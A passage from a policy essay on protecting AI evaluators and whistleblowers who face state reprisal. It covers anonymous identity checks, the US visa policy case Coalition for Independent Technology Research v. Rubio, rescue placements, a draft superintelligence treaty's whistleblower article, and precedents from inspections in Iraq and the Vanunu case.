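| A trusted body checks her identity privately | A real employee can still invent a result | Hidden unless the body asks about them | A real employee can also work for a security service | The body can leak the name, lose it to hackers or have to surrender it |
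| An editor knows her | The editor can question her and inspect her logs, but may not spot a good forgery | The editor may know of them, but readers do not | The editor may trust the wrong person | One person can expose or pressure her |
| Others repeat the test | The best check, if they can use the same model | A true result may still be part of a one-sided selection | An infiltrator can report a real flaw for a hidden purpose | Nobody needs to hold the name |
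| She gives her name later | Readers must wait to question her | Hidden until then | Hidden until then | Anyone who holds the name can release it early |

A recent example of private identity checks is "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter by employees of leading AI companies. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On 28 July 2026 the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 267 anonymous ones that listed only an employer, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

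Signers had to use a company email address or send proof of employment, such as a photograph of a staff badge, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Readers could therefore be fairly confident that an unnamed signer worked in the industry. But the check did not establish whether the signer had relevant expertise, and an employer that monitors its email might notice the confirmation message.

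The unnamed signers were also hidden among many colleagues. Huxiu estimated that 533 signatures from Anthropic represented about a quarter of its staff, which implies roughly 2,100 employees. Excluding those who signed by name, at least 1,600 people could have been behind an anonymous Anthropic signature. Each open signature slightly reduces that number, so a large public campaign can make its few remaining anonymous supporters easier to find.

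The letter is a much easier case than the evaluator's because it expressed an opinion, so nobody needed to verify a test result, and because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. A list of Chinese employees who had reported dangerous results would be far more valuable to a security service. The body that checks these employees should look at each document, destroy it if the law allows, and keep only a note that the person passed. This would make later disputes harder to settle, but nobody could steal the documents.

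A promise of confidentiality may not bind a court. OONI warns volunteers that their messages to it are not legally privileged, so the police could obtain them with a subpoena. An AI safety institute should give evaluators a similar warning before it asks for their names. It should also choose someone to keep the names in a country whose courts are unlikely to help the evaluator's government.

An editor or an experienced researcher can check more than employment. For example, Narayanan and Zevenbergen mention that an anonymous internet provider in Pakistan let researchers analyse a large dataset on censorship there. The researchers knew the provider and could ask about gaps in the data, but readers had to take their word that it was genuine. An editor who vouches for an evaluator should at least say what he examined, because readers can't tell from "the editor knows the author" whether he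 spent a week studying her logs or only met her socially.

Independent replication requires the least trust in an unnamed contributor. If an evaluator in another country gets the same result from a public model, it hardly matters who suggested the test. But a company could still send an institute only the flaws in a competitor's models, and each result could be replicated. The institute should therefore run the same test on other companies' models before comparing them. Evaluators can replicate a result on an unreleased model only if the developer allows it.

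Delayed naming lets a researcher claim credit once she has left the country or the government has changed. She can prepare by using a hash function, a standard calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint. She puts her name and a long random password in a file, and the institute prints the file's fingerprint with the report. If she later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the printed fingerprint. Without the password, an investigator could calculate the fingerprint of each name on a list of 200 suspects and find hers in seconds.

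The fingerprint would show that whoever prepared the report had already chosen her name, but not that she did the work. The file would also be dangerous to keep at home, so a colleague abroad might have to hold it. A delay that seems long enough when she publishes may prove too short. Iran arrested Jowkar a second time more than two years after the last of his group left prison, and relatives may remain within the government's reach for decades.

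### The case for named authors

Academic journals generally expect authors to give their names. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and agreed to answer for it. Everyone who meets all four conditions should be listed as an author, and authors should disclose relationships that might bias them.

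These rules protect readers in ways that a private identity check does not. If a result looks wrong, other scientists know whom to ask, and the author's university can investigate. Readers can see that a researcher who praises a company's model owns shares in that company, or has already had to withdraw two papers. An unnamed fraudster can publish again without readers seeing that record. Medical journals have particular reason to care because drug companies have paid hidden writers to draft articles that appeared under academics' names.

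The rules work less well when answering questions could lead to prison. An author arrested by her government cannot explain her data, and one still working under its supervision may have to withdraw a true result. But if her foreign colleagues left her out and signed as if they had done everything, they would mislead readers about where the evidence came from and receive credit for her work.

It is more honest to state in the paper that an unnamed person contributed, what she did and who checked her identity. The wording needs care, since "an evaluator at the developer" makes her easier to identify than "a contributor" does. The named authors should repeat as much of her work as they can, take responsibility for it, and state which parts they could not repeat. They should also ask her about conflicts of interest and disclose any that would not identify her.

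If nobody else can repeat the central test, the institute should publish the report as a warning that still needs confirmation. It can ask the developer to let an independent evaluator run the test, without saying whether its information came from inside the company. A refusal would not prove the warning true, because developers have other reasons to keep outsiders away from an unreleased model.

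## Foreign technology researchers under United States visa policy

Some foreign researchers in the United States have also stopped putting their names on their work. In 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners it held responsible for censoring Americans, and it later used the policy against people who study social media. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an American association, sued, and federal judge James Boasberg suspended the policy in July 2026. The case matters for AI safety because an evaluator fleeing a hostile government might well choose to go to the United States.

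### What the policy covers

*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), Judge Boasberg's opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, sets out the law and the policy in detail. American immigration law lets the Secretary of State exclude or deport a foreigner whose presence could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". He generally may not exclude or deport someone for opinions or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless he personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake and notifies committees of Congress.

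Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the policy on 28 May 2025, in a press release about foreign officials. An internal memo approved five days earlier was broader, covering any foreign national "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring protected expression, as well as that person's immediate family. Most of its examples were things only governments can do, such as threatening people with arrest, fining platforms or detaining their employees. The State Department first used the policy that July, against a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court and several of his colleagues and relatives.

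In a December 2025 cable to consular staff, the State Department extended the policy to ordinary jobs. It told officers to search the work histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreigners. Officers were to try to refuse a visa to anyone who had worked on fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, combating misinformation, or trust and safety (protecting a platform's users from abuse). The department never released the cable, but NPR reported its contents and the government acknowledged that it existed.

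On 23 December Rubio barred five Europeans from the country:

| Person | Position | Work the department objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European Commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Elon Musk that his platform, X, could face penalties under European law |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Reports on online hate and disinformation, and campaigns urging advertisers and platforms to act on them |
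| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index | Ratings of how likely news sites were to carry disinformation |
| Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | Leaders of HateAid, a German non-profit | Helping targets of online abuse to get it removed |

Ahmed was already living in the United States as a permanent resident. Rubio had decided four days earlier that the government could deport him, and Ahmed received no advance notice. In a separate lawsuit, he obtained a temporary court order against his detention.

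Neither the memo's examples nor the cable's list of jobs mentions AI safety or evaluation. An evaluator who tests whether a model can break into a power station does none of the listed jobs. But AI developers also employ compliance and trust-and-safety staff, and a consular officer might think that someone who tests a chatbot for false claims about elections is combating misinformation. An official could also use Ball and Hackemann's argument to call a model's safeguards censorship.

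In a statement about the lawsuit, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) said the policy already targeted people who study AI's effects on children. This claim goes further than the evidence, because the department's reasons for the five bans concerned online speech. The policy could plausibly be used against AI evaluators, but there is no known case of this.

### The lawsuit and the government's reply

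Researchers formed the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022, after Meta demanded that two academics at New York University stop studying how disinformation spread on its service. The coalition has about 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, including the groups that Ahmed and Melford lead. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, accused the government of a "brazen and far-reaching campaign of censorship". The coalition argued that the visa policy punished people for their views, was too vague for anyone to know what it forbade, and broke the law on how government agencies must act.

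According to the coalition's members, some who lived in the United States on visas missed its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared that officials would not let them back in. Others refused to put their names to its report on the state of independent technology research, and many no longer signed in at meetings or kept a shared record of their work. In *Technology Researchers Ask Court to Block Trump Policy Threatening Deportation for Work* (2026), a statement from the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represented the coalition, Melford said that she had cancelled meetings with American colleagues and funders.

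All of this evidence came from people who wanted the policy to end, and it did not show how many of the 500 members had changed their plans. Still, the accounts were consistent, and some witnesses gave their names. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, told the court that she censored her own writing and considered the risk of detention when deciding whether to accept speaking invitations, even within the United States.

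The government replied that the policy was for people who helped foreign governments to censor Americans, and that the coalition had suffered no injury (Lotshaw, 2026, *Feds Want Research Coalition's Visa Censorship Suit Tossed*). It argued that members who stayed at home did so by choice. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that the policy punished conduct, not speech (Radsch, 2026, *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court*). Radsch belongs to the coalition, but the court's opinion gives a similar account. The lawyer told Boasberg that someone who simply argued for content moderation and had no link to a foreign government had "nothing to fear".

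Boasberg asked how that was consistent with the five bans. The lawyer said he did not have the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those five people. This was a weak answer, because Rubio had announced the bans as examples of the policy and warned others doing similar work to "reverse course".

### What the court decided

On 14 July Boasberg ruled that the policy probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He accepted that the government could act against foreign officials who use state power to silence Americans, but the department had not connected Ahmed, Melford or the leaders of HateAid with such power. In practice, the policy threatened foreigners who wanted platforms to moderate more, while those who wanted less moderation had no comparable reason to worry.

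Boasberg also had to weigh the policy's lawful uses against its unlawful ones, because a court will not normally suspend a whole policy over a few unlawful decisions. The Brazilian case was probably lawful, and Breton's was a closer call than the others because he had written to Musk while in office. Boasberg weighed these against the remaining bans and a standing instruction that applied to every H-1B applicant with the kind of job history the policy targeted. He thought the unlawful uses were probably substantial enough to justify suspending the whole policy.

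The government's best argument is that courts usually defer to officials about whom to admit. Boasberg answered that this policy also burdened an American organisation and reached people already living in the country, and that it would probably fail even a deferential test. Another court might disagree, at least about people abroad. The D.C. Circuit hears appeals from Boasberg's court, and one of its judges wrote in a case about sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court that the First Amendment does not protect the speech of foreigners outside the United States (D.C. Circuit 2026). The ruling therefore seems more likely to keep protecting researchers already in the United States than those applying for visas from abroad.

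Boasberg issued a stay, which suspends a policy, instead of an injunction, which orders officials to do or stop doing something. Immigration law restricts injunctions against its deportation provisions, but the appeals court had held three weeks earlier that this restriction does not apply to stays. The stay can also benefit researchers who are not members of the coalition.

The stay lasts only while the case continues, and Boasberg did not lift any of the five bans or decide whether the government could deport Ahmed. The coalition later asked him to clarify the order. He partly agreed and asked both sides for more arguments, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), which lists no appeal among the court filings.

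### How an association can sue for people who fear being named

An association can sue on behalf of members who could have sued themselves, or because the government has harmed the association's own work. The coalition argued both grounds, but Boasberg ruled only on the second.

To show harm to itself, the coalition had to prove two things:

1. The policy had made its normal activities noticeably harder. It had lost contributors to its report, speakers for its public work and participants at its events, and had stopped holding events in the United States.
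2. It had spent money or staff time on repairing that damage. It had split its annual summit in two, with one meeting in the United States and one abroad, so that nobody had to cross a border. This cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the coalition also dropped planned workshops on access to data.

Money spent on campaigning against a policy does not count as an injury, because otherwise any group could create one by objecting to something. The coalition also had to show that the policy had caused the harm, even though its members had chosen to withdraw. Boasberg found their reaction predictable, since Rubio had punished the leaders of two member organisations and threatened to add more people to the list.

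The opinion identifies one witness only as "Member A". Member A had avoided foreign travel and stayed in a behind-the-scenes role, and told the court that they would be much more likely to take a public role if the policy ended. This evidence supported the case, but the coalition was able to sue because of its own losses. This is an open form of intermediated partnership, because anyone can see who is suing and read the arguments even though some of the people affected remain unnamed.

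The coalition could also bring a lawsuit that its members might not have been able to bring themselves. Immigration law sends most challenges to a deportation through a separate process, which ends in an appeals court after a final order. In 1999 the Supreme Court used a related rule to stop a lawsuit by people already facing deportation who said the government had singled them out for their political ties. Boasberg held that these limits did not apply to the coalition because it has no visa and cannot be deported.

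Leaving a name out of a public document does not always hide it from the government. In an unrelated case, COE's *Renewed Motion to Enforce* (2026) notes that a court let the association file documents identifying some of its members under seal, which keeps them from the public. If the government is the opposing party, its lawyers may still see sealed documents, so before giving evidence, a member should ask who will learn her name.

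The coalition asked Boasberg to bar the government from using information from the lawsuit for immigration enforcement and from retaliating against anyone who took part. He refused, saying that the request was too broad and that the remaining danger was too hypothetical now that he had suspended the policy. The coalition could still return with evidence of a specific threat. One of its lawyers overstated what researchers had won by saying, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), that they could now work without fear of retaliatory visa denials or deportations.

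An AI safety association could use the same approach if officials began to target evaluators. It would need reports, meetings or training that predated the threat, and dated records of who withdrew and what it cost to keep the work going. A group formed only to bring the lawsuit would have little work of its own that the threat could harm, and would probably have to sue on behalf of its members.

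### How the position differs from China and Russia

The coalition won the suspension about four months after it sued. Nikitin waited nearly four years from his arrest to his acquittal, and China's new exit rules do not specify who would hear a challenge to a ban. The American penalties were also much lighter than the treason sentences Russian researchers have faced. *Amicus Briefs Say Trump Immigration Policy Chills Researchers' Speech* (Bhatti and Muchhal, 2026) describes the arguments three outside groups filed in support of the coalition. Critics also attacked the policy in the press.

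But some of the policy's effects resembled those of China's restrictions on its researchers. China can forbid a researcher to leave, while a foreigner in the United States may decide not to leave because she cannot be sure of returning. In both countries, she may also have to guess what an unpublished instruction says. The coalition's victory did not give noncitizens a secure right to stay, because the law Rubio used remains in force and he can still make individual decisions under it.

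Deportation would also be far more dangerous for some researchers than for the five Europeans, who presumably had safe countries to return to. An evaluator who fled after warning foreigners about her government's model could be sent back to that government if she lost her American visa, unless she had asylum or another country would take her.

American citizens cannot be deported, but they can be pressured in other ways. A congressional committee investigated the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. The programme also faced private lawsuits, lost its funding and leadership, and eventually closed.

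### Visa rules that apply to everyone

Other immigration measures can force scientists out of the United States without targeting their research. A rule due to take effect on 15 September 2026 would have limited most foreign students to four years in the country, although doctorates often take longer. The government said the rule would reduce fraud and overstaying. A judge in Boston blocked it nationwide on 14 September, according to News India Times' *Judge Blocks DHS Rule Limiting Foreign Students To Four-Year Stays* (2026). The government has continued to defend the rule as critical for national security, as Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule* reported.

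A doctoral student in AI safety could lose her place under such a rule, but a student of medieval poetry could too, so the AI student's departure would not be evidence of reprisal. Counts of attacks on AI researchers should therefore separate such departures from reprisals. The distinction matters less to someone planning where to live, because she has to leave either way.

### Planning for more than one host country

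A country can become unsafe for a researcher after she has moved there. Rubio announced his policy in May 2025, and by December officials were applying it to a permanent resident. An institute that helps an evaluator relocate should therefore arrange a second host country before she needs it. Ideally, she would already have a visa for that country and an employer there who has agreed to hire her, since both can take months to arrange. The two governments should preferably not be so close politically that they are likely to adopt the same policy.

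Her family needs the same preparation, because the May 2025 memo also covered immediate relatives. The institute should agree with her on what would make her move, such as a published rule that names her kind of work, or an action against a colleague who does the same job. If she waits for an official letter, she may get no more warning than Ahmed did. She should also be able to use her research records and computers from the second country, unless export rules forbid it, so that she can keep working after a sudden move.

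Before travelling, a foreign researcher should get legal advice on whether she can return. Her colleagues can reduce the need for travel by holding linked meetings in two countries, as the coalition did. Linked meetings are expensive for a small organisation, as is keeping a post open for someone who may never use it, but several institutes could share the cost.

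## Refuge, whistleblowing and inspection of AI research

An evaluator who has to leave her country needs an employer abroad. Several organisations already help academics find one. Scholars at Risk, the network that publicised Min Zin's arrest in China, also finds temporary university posts for people in danger. The Institute of International Education in New York runs the Scholar Rescue Fund, which by its own count has supported more than 1,000 scholars since 2002. Cara, a British charity, began in 1933 by helping academics whom the Nazis had dismissed. The German and French governments pay for similar programmes.

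### Who can get a rescue placement

The applicant sends her academic record, references and an account of the threat. Staff check these, then look for a university that wants someone in her field. The Scholar Rescue Fund normally offers up to $25,000 for a year and expects the host university to match it. A post can take months to arrange even when nobody doubts the danger. These programmes also have more applicants than places.

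Programs that help threatened scholars usually require a doctorate, or the highest degree in the applicant's field, and experience of teaching or research at a university or similar institution. An evaluator at a Chinese AI company who has a doctorate and has published papers might well qualify. A colleague who joined the company after a bachelor's degree and has written only internal reports probably would not, even if she ran the same tests. Funds for human rights defenders, such as the EU-supported ProtectDefenders.eu, do not require an academic career, but she would have to persuade them that testing AI models is human rights work.

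A placement also gives her less than asylum would. It usually lasts a year or two, and she stays on a visa that the host government can withdraw. That government may hesitate to admit her if she comes from a laboratory under ministry supervision, because officials cannot easily tell a fugitive from a spy. If her own government has banned her from leaving, she cannot take up the post.

AI safety institutes could fill part of this gap by paying for fellowships that are open to company staff. They should ask an established rescue programme to assess the threat to applicants, since few institutes have experience with this.

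### Publicity after an arrest

Once the police have arrested someone, an offer of a post abroad is not much help, and outside organisations have to decide whether to make the case public. Scholars at Risk did so for Min Zin within months. Its campaigns usually set out the known facts and ask members and the public to write to the officials responsible. China suspected Min Zin of spying, and the network put his academic reasons for travelling on record. This gives journalists and diplomats something to ask about and shows his jailers that people abroad are watching. But it gives China little reason to release him unless the attention harms something China values.

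Supporters of Youlin Chen, the seismologist detained in Beijing, had tried private diplomacy, but it had apparently not freed him by the time his case became public.

Two cases are too few to show which approach works better. Both men are also Americans, whose government can speak for them. A Chinese evaluator in a Chinese jail would have no such government, so publicity might be the only pressure anyone could apply.

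Publicity is hardest to use when a researcher's finding is the alleged offence. If a campaign announces that she warned a foreign institute about a model, it may supply the evidence prosecutors lack. Her supporters could describe her job and published work and leave out the warning, without denying it.

### Why whistleblower laws help little

The EU's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, so an employer may not dismiss or demote them for reporting. In the United States, senators from both parties proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025. It would let employees who suffered retaliation for reporting AI dangers complain to the Labor Department and seek reinstatement and double back pay.

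These laws are written for cases in which an employer retaliates and the government stops it. If a ministry has ordered an evaluator's arrest, the evaluator would be asking one part of the state to punish another. Neither law binds a laboratory in Beijing. Even in Europe, the whistleblower rules leave national laws on classified information in place, so an evaluator whose finding is a state secret has less protection than one who reports a breach of consumer law.

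Lessons from ordinary whistleblowing may also mislead people who design protections for researchers in hostile states. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that only 13 percent of the whistleblowers it examined, about four people, sought anonymity. That figure may understate the need for anonymity, because people who were too frightened to report leave no case to study. In a police state, they may far outnumber whistleblowers.

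The same study suggests that an international whistleblower programme could discourage countries from cheating on an AI agreement, because someone would be more likely to expose them. Several researchers have tried to work out what such a programme would need.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop countries from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead it. Governments would ban very large training runs and some kinds of AI research, and inspectors would monitor the specialised chips that AI needs. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

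Inspectors might miss a secret project inside a military base, so the treaty also relies on people who know about one. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear inspection system has no equivalent protection. If a scientist tells international inspectors about a hidden reactor, nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty stops her government from punishing her. Article X of their draft would fill that gap:

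| Subject | What governments would promise |
|---|---|
| People covered | To protect anyone with material information who reports in good faith, including employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help or are at risk |
| Reports covered | To accept credible information about actual, attempted or planned violations, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction |
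| Retaliation | To prevent dismissal, blacklisting, threats, prosecution, imprisonment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement, and to treat contracts that forbid such reports as void |
| Identity | To provide secure reporting channels, with the option of anonymity, and to reveal a name only when strictly necessary |
| Escape | To offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, with safe-conduct travel documents and help with secure transit |

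A government that mistreated a whistleblower, or exposed her identity without authority, would violate the treaty. The treaty's executive council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The draft lets the council recommend "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, only to prevent the development of superintelligence, so they would not apply to a case about one person's treatment.

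The council would begin with two members, the United States and China. A whistleblower from either country would therefore depend on a body in which her own government had a seat.

The draft's rules on confidentiality also seem to conflict. One paragraph requires the treaty's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but another requires it to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If the second rule prevailed, a Chinese evaluator who reported to the technical body would in effect be reporting to the Chinese government. The drafters could fix this by explicitly exempting names and details that might identify someone, but both governments would have to agree to let the body withhold that information from them.

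The definition may not cover every serious warning. If the developer broke the treaty by training the model that could break into a power station, the evaluator could report the breach and be covered as a whistleblower. If the training was lawful, she would have to argue that the model posed a serious risk of human extinction, and a blackout probably would not qualify.

Scher and colleagues suggest that asylum for AI whistleblowers build on the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a "well-founded fear of being persecuted". They think governments might have to amend or supplement it so that AI whistleblowing counts as a ground for protection. They cite two American laws as precedents. A 1949 law let the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year, with their immediate families, if this served national security or intelligence. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists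 from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had expertise in weapons or other high technology.

These laws show that a government can admit people at risk when it wants their knowledge. That offers some reassurance to a senior engineer, but less to a junior evaluator who has already disclosed everything she knows in one report.

### Reporting under state surveillance

A whistleblower has to get her message out before anyone can protect her. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, but say little about how these would work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) go into more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

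Encrypted messages do not solve the problem, because a camera may be pointing at the sender's screen or someone may have tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose meetings in person, which would work roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors secure a building near the AI developer's offices.
2. The agreement obliges the developer to send relevant employees there at regular intervals, whether or not they have anything to report.
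3. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation does not give anyone away.
4. The employee reads what her employer has declared about her own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see, and tells the inspectors if the declaration is false.

The third step is especially useful because if 200 people visit the building in a month, their government cannot tell from the visits which of them spoke. However, the inspectors would undo that protection if they then asked about a test that only a few people saw. They would need to wait or ask about several other tests as well, which could be hard to justify if the danger was urgent.

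A developer might leave someone off the list or send an impostor. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the list with published papers and social media, and check that each visitor knows what someone in their stated job should know. Sending everyone would be impractical for the largest suppliers, some of which have around 100,000 employees.

Whether anyone would speak is another matter. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A simple calculation shows how much both matter. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of reporting, then

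*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting staff at Microsoft. The table compares a secret project of that size with one limited to 20 people, using invented values for *p*:

| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |

A government that picks a small, loyal team can be fairly confident that nobody will talk. Team members influence one another, so one arrest could silence the whole team, and one resignation could encourage others to speak. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report anything.

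### Interviews with researchers

Inspectors can also question researchers who have not come forward. Someone who would never approach a foreign inspector might answer a direct question, or give an answer that conflicts with a colleague's. An interview that everyone in the laboratory has to attend is easier to explain afterwards than a voluntary report.

The proposals differ on who else should attend interviews with researchers. Scher and Thiergart want interviews in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Under the 2025 draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would conduct interviews, and the researcher's home state could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also suggests oversight by the researcher's country of origin. Such oversight could stop a foreign official from bullying the researcher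 or trying to extract trade secrets. But if she fears her own government, an official from that government could stop her from speaking at all.

As a compromise, someone from a third country could watch or conduct the interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national inspection office could hire citizens of other countries as interviewers. The researcher's government could still receive a list of topics beforehand and complain if the interviewer strayed from them.

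Aaron Scher concluded in his 2026 paper that whistleblower programmes and interviews "would be straightforward to implement", unlike methods of checking what AI chips are doing, which need years of research. Scher and Thiergart had earlier rated both programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. The two assessments are not independent, since Scher helped to write both, as well as the draft treaty. The earlier one also assumes that governments strongly support cooperation. With that support, setting up an office and training interviewers should be fairly quick. It is harder to know whether frightened people would use them, but nuclear history offers some evidence.

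### Citizens as inspectors: Rotblat and Vanunu

Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who helped found the Pugwash conferences, wanted ordinary citizens to help enforce a ban on nuclear weapons, an idea he called societal verification. Every country that signed the ban would have to pass a law making it each citizen's right and duty to report violations to an international authority. He expected scientists and engineers to be especially useful, because no government could build a bomb without them.

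The law would also mean that a scientist who told foreigners about a secret weapons programme was obeying her country's law instead of betraying her country. That could matter to people who are loyal to their country but worried about what it is doing. But a government could still pass the law and ignore it, as the Soviet Union did with many of the rights in its constitution.

Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, had no such law to rely on. In 1986 he gave the *Sunday Times* in London a description of the plant and photographs he had secretly taken there. Nuclear scientists who checked his account for the newspaper concluded that Israel had a much larger arsenal than outsiders had believed. Before the article appeared, an Israeli agent persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by ship.

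An Israeli court convicted the nuclear whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu of treason and espionage in 1988, after a closed trial, and sentenced him to 18 years. He spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, the authorities barred him from leaving the country, restricted his contact with foreigners, and repeatedly renewed those orders.

Even a treaty like Rotblat's would have protected Vanunu only if Israel had signed it. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a breach of it, and no international body had a duty to help him. AI whistleblowers could face the same problem if their government did not join an agreement. The draft treaty promises asylum to people who bring information to any member country, but its ban on retaliation would bind only member governments.

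Israel seized Vanunu after he had already gone abroad. The draft's provisions on secure transit address part of this danger, but a host country would also have to protect a whistleblower from her first conversation until publication, while others check her evidence and her government may already be looking for her.

### Private interviews in Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In Iraq, the United Nations tried something close to the current proposals. Security Council Resolution 1441, passed unanimously in November 2002, let weapons inspectors interview anyone they chose, wherever they chose, without Iraqi officials present. They could also take interviewees and their families out of the country for the interviews. The first inspectors began work less than three weeks after the resolution passed, so the claim that interviews can start quickly is fair.

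Few people agreed to private interviews. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Security Council that his team had asked 11 people for interviews in Baghdad. All 11 had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on speaking at the government's monitoring office. By 7 March the team had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had agreed to the team's terms, seven of them in the previous week.

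No one left Iraq for an interview. Blix said on 7 March that he intended to request interviews abroad soon, because it was difficult to rule out undue influence inside the country. The inspectors withdrew 11 days later, and the American-led invasion began on 20 March.

The scientists had good reason to be careful. A person who spoke privately could not prove afterwards what she had said, and some people wanted to record their interviews, presumably to show officials. Leaving would have meant deciding which relatives to take. President George W. Bush said in January 2003 that Saddam Hussein had ordered that scientists who cooperated with inspectors be killed, along with their families. American intelligence about Iraq was often wrong, but the scientists' fear was plausible. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, had defected to Jordan.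 He returned the following year after the government promised him a pardon, and members of his own clan killed him within days.

After the invasion, American-led investigators found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons that many foreign governments had believed existed. Many of the scientists who had denied knowing about any were probably telling the truth, but few people believed them because everyone knew they were afraid. Fear can therefore harm an innocent government as well as its scientists. A government that wants inspectors to believe its AI researchers has a reason to let them speak freely.

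The Security Council imposed the interviews on Iraq when it was facing invasion, while an AI treaty would depend on consent. A government that wanted the treaty to work might put less pressure on its researchers than Iraq did. But neither China nor the United States is likely to grant powers as broad as those Iraq accepted under threat of war.

Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The convention also lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. These routine interviews may be a better model for AI than those under Resolution 1441, because staff expect them and an invitation does not single anyone out as a possible defector.

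### False reports

Asylum and money could tempt people to invent violations. In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, sought asylum in Germany and told its intelligence service that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials gave him the code name Curveball. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, relied heavily on his account when he argued at the UN Security Council in February 2003 for action against Iraq. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

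Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after someone had independently confirmed a report. This condition works reasonably well for cash rewards. In the American programme for reporting financial fraud, which Scher takes as a model, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects, so there is usually nothing to pay until a case has succeeded.

Host governments cannot wait that long to decide on asylum, because a whistleblower may be in danger as soon as she speaks. They could base the decision on the danger she faces, as they already do under refugee law, and judge the truth of her report separately. Some people who lied would then receive protection, since a government may persecute someone as readily for a false accusation as for a true one. That seems less harmful than sending honest people home because nobody could confirm their reports in time. Separate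 decisions would also let inspectors reject a report without seeming to condemn the person who made it.

### Disguised espionage

Governments also have reason to fear that inspectors are spies. During the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used an earlier UN inspection team in Iraq to collect information for their own purposes. This became public in January 1999 and helped to discredit the team, which the Security Council replaced later that year. An AI inspector who asked how a model worked could be checking for a violation or collecting ideas for a competitor at home.

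Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what whistleblowers may disclose. An employee could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but not hand over models, data or code. The two sides would also agree on the questions inspectors could ask. If an inspector pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell her employer, who could complain.

These limits would help an honest whistleblower, because she could show that she had stayed within them. But an employer that may ask staff whether inspectors behaved properly also has an excuse to question them about the whole conversation, which could hurt her. The agreement should let employees take complaints about inspectors' conduct to a neutral office, and forbid employers to ask about anything else in the conversation.

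Rewarding whistleblowers with money makes it harder for them to rebut accusations of espionage. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying whistleblowers could look like paying citizens to defect from their own countries. A treaty could instead cover only whistleblowers' losses and expenses, such as lost salary, legal fees and the cost of moving their families. Fewer people might come forward, but prosecutors would have less evidence of a motive.

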